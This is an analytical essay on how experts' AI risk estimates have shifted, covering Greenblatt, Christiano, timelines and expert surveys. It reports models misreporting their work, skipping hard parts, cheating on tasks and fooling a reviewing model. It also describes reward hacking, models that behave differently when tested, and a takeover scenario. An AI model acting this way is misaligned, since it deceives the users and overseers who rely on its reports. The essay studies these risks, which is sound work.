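Ryan Greenblatt doubts that current models are so well aligned. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he described working with both Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that had encouraged Leike, and its successor. On long, difficult tasks they often skipped the trickier parts, claimed to have finished and wrote reports that made the work look better than it was. On the hardest tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. When he asked another copy of the model to review the work, it was sometimes fooled.

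He doesn't think these models have a hidden plan. His best guess is that training rewards the appearance of success when real success is hard to check, and that the resulting habits carry over into ordinary use. If labs don't solve this problem, he expects it to be catastrophic in much more capable systems.

Leike and Greenblatt could both be right about what they saw. The audits mostly test for dramatic misbehaviour such as blackmail, while Greenblatt was watching for sloppy and misleading work. He admits that he uses the models in unusual ways, with little supervision and near the limits of their ability. But his complaint bears directly on Leike's plan, because he found the models least trustworthy on open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check, and alignment research is full of such tasks.

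He also gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or would at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. He can therefore consistently remain worried if the visible problems shrink, since he predicted that they probably would, but he should become more worried if they don't.

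The post is mostly about technical problems, but Greenblatt also treats the models' faults as evidence about the companies. A lab that releases such models may be sloppy because it is in a hurry, and he thought Anthropic's descriptions of its models would lead readers to expect much better behaviour than he saw. A reader could reasonably change both parts of an estimate after reading the post. The post gives no earlier assessment by Greenblatt, so it doesn't show whether his technical pessimism had risen or fallen.

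### What is inside Greenblatt's 35%

Greenblatt's overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover has hardly moved. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he told Shlegeris that he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, and the chance of AI development going catastrophically wrong in any way, including people using AI to seize power, at 50%. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%".

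The earlier figure had no deadline, while 35% by 2040 leaves out any takeover after that date, so even an unchanged percentage would imply slightly more worry. However, he gave the second figure offhand, in answer to a loosely worded question, and a difference this small could easily be noise.

Most of his 35% seems to depend on what people do. He had put the risk at 7% under the most cautious of the plans he described in 2025, so if the world were certain to follow that plan, his estimate would fall by 28 points. (The higher figures in *AI 2040* would make this drop smaller.) Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him describing the risk as "very elastic to how much people try".

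On the podcast he explained how a fixable problem could still end in takeover. Labs reward AI systems for appearing to succeed, and the systems learn to cheat in increasingly elaborate ways. When developers discover a trick, they train the systems not to use it, but undiscovered tricks may remain. Incidents become rarer but more serious. The United States and China both know nobody has fixed the underlying problem, but neither wants to fall behind, so they carry on until the systems are strong enough to take control.

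Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that ordinary measures, such as testing each fix properly and letting outsiders check, would be enough to prevent this. But these would cost money and slow the companies down, and he could easily imagine the situation being "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged". He compared it to the response to COVID-19. A forecaster with this view has some technical pessimism, because the problem won't go away by itself, but expects most of the danger to come from people not paying to solve it.

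### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 was more urgent. Christiano invented the standard method of training AI on human feedback while leading alignment work at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a lone person facing the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which he gave that figure.

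| Period | Assumption | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| One year | Developers race ahead without precautions | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the examiner (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). Better grading should help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Like Leike, he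 hoped that AI systems would solve the remaining problems.

He is also pessimistic about the labs' security. He said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and could have copied most of their work on algorithms. If a lab later slowed down because its models looked dangerous, a rival country could use work stolen this way to race ahead. He therefore wanted labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take at least several months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared this view.

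Neither concern explains why Christiano was so much more alarmed about the near future. He had discussed the basic danger in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he was then better known for expecting AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. To explain his change of view, he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results show that AI is advancing fast, but not that it is harder to align or that its developers are less careful.

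He gave about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk implies roughly a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Someone who accepted that 30% but put the chance of superintelligence that year at 1 in 30 would estimate the risk at 1%. The whole difference between 1% and 10% could come from timing. This calculation is rough because a weaker system might also be able to take over, and his two figures may assume different speeds of development.

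The three-year figures can mislead in the other direction. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the warning as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. The estimate applies only to that scenario, and Christiano hoped that governments would slow development down. He still thought the risk would be exceptionally high if they did.

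### Shorter timelines as a separate cause

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrived, and that any catastrophe would follow quickly. After a year of fast progress, the forecaster expects superintelligence much sooner.

| Estimate | Before | After |
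|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence by 2035 | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2035 | 9% | 21% |
| Chance of superintelligence by 2100 | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 28.5% | 29.4% |

The estimate for 2035 more than doubles, from 9% to 21%, although the forecaster thinks no worse of the technology or the labs. A newspaper that reported only this increase might well attribute it to a lab scandal that year.

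Shorter timelines can also affect the other parts of an estimate, because they leave researchers and governments less time to act and may tempt labs to skip tests. In the example, the risk from superintelligence might rise from 30% to 40% for these reasons, which would bring the estimate for 2035 to 28%. Of the 19 points added, 7 would come from worse prospects for safety and 12 from the earlier date alone.

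Greenblatt's timelines seem to have shortened somewhat. In February 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which put his median at about 2033. By August 2026 his median was 2030 or 2031. Shorter timelines might explain a small rise in his estimate for 2040, if there was one.

A reader can also encounter several reasons for pessimism at once. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that recent events had made him realise that transformative changes might come within months instead of years, and that Christiano's interview had pushed him further in that direction. In the same post, he repeated Christiano's warnings about the labs' poor security. A reader whom the post made more worried would have had good reason to revise both their timeline and their view of the labs'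 security, and might find it hard to say which had changed more.

Assuming that AI has reached a stated level of ability removes most of the effect of timing from a risk estimate. Hubinger's figures come close to this, since they concern what certain kinds of training produce, not when labs will do that training. Christiano's 10% depends heavily on timing because it covers a single year.

### Interviews and repeated surveys

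*Big Picture AI Safety* is a good source on expert opinion early in the period. It draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, before the heads of Superalignment resigned. The interviewer asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how this would most likely happen, and how probable it was. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

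At least four of the experts interviewed stressed recklessness or a lack of care at AI companies when describing how disaster might happen. The number may be higher, because the interviewer counted only those who raised the subject themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the underlying issue was that people are "really bad at solving global coordination problems". Some experts also thought the safety community had made a mistake by supporting leading AI companies and so encouraging a race. Some experts were therefore already pessimistic about institutions before most of the disputed events, although these answers can't show how much that pessimism grew afterwards.

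In the same interviews, some people expressed technical doubts. Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he wasn't optimistic that researchers would find good ways to align AI. Adam Gleave, of FAR AI, thought it was an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover. That is almost exactly the question needed to separate the two kinds of pessimism, but the interviewer did not ask everyone.

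In larger surveys, similar groups have answered the same question more than once. AI researchers did so in 2022 and 2023, in the survey described earlier, and the LEAP panel did so in 2025 and 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel's members estimated how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies.

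| Survey | Dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances, or from inability to control AI | Medians unchanged at 5% and 10% |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 2023–2024, once | Existential catastrophe from AI | No median reported |
| LEAP panel | Mid-2025 and April–May 2026 | How great an impact AI will have by 2040 | Higher the second time |

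The unchanged medians are weaker evidence of stable opinion than they look. People tend to give round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a fair number of respondents can change their minds without moving the median. The medians could also have stayed the same if technical pessimism fell and institutional pessimism rose enough to offset it. On another question in the 2023 survey, which didn't mention a cause, 2,704 researchers gave a median of 5% to human-level AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

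The LEAP panel came to expect AI to have a greater impact, which could be good or bad. Its answers suggest that shorter timelines were a common reason for concern by 2026, but not that experts had come to think worse of alignment research or the labs.

None of these surveys asked about technical difficulty and lab conduct separately. The question about an inability to control AI could cover both, since a lab could lose control because nobody knew how to keep it or because its managers skipped the necessary work. Bensinger's 2021 survey came closer to separating them, but it ran only once and the two causes it asked about overlapped.

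The experts' timelines also differed widely. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites figures in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI by 2047, while forecasters on Metaculus expected it by 2031. Even if these two groups agreed completely about alignment and the labs, they would give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2040.

### Whose changes of mind are on record

People are more likely to publish an essay when they have something striking to say. Someone who thought in 2022 that alignment was moderately hard and still thinks so in 2026 has little reason to write about it, so the public record probably makes opinion look less stable than it was. Yudkowsky and Soares are a partial exception, because their view is extreme enough to attract readers to a book even though it hasn't changed.

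The record also depends on where its writers work. Greenblatt observed that AI company employees were especially likely to believe that current models are well aligned. They may know more, since they can see tests that outsiders can't. They may also use the models mostly for ordinary programming, where he thinks the faults are less common, or have absorbed a view that suits their employer. And people who think alignment is hopeless are less likely to take a job at a lab. For any of these reasons, a collection of essays by lab staff would sound more optimistic than the field as a whole, even if nobody had changed their mind.

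Following the same person over time reduces this problem, but people change jobs. Leike worked at OpenAI when he voiced his concerns in 2024 and at Anthropic when he wrote his hopeful essay in 2026. The audits he cites are real evidence, and his willingness to describe a memo whose worries turned out to be wrong counts in his favour. But he was judging his own employer's work, and he might have been slower to see the same progress from outside.

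The interviews have gaps at both the pessimistic and optimistic ends. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was available to take part, although many interviewees criticised the institute. Everyone in the sample at least partly accepted that AI could be an existential risk. People who were worried in 2022 and had since lost interest would not appear in the interviews, and they would be unlikely to write an essay explaining why.
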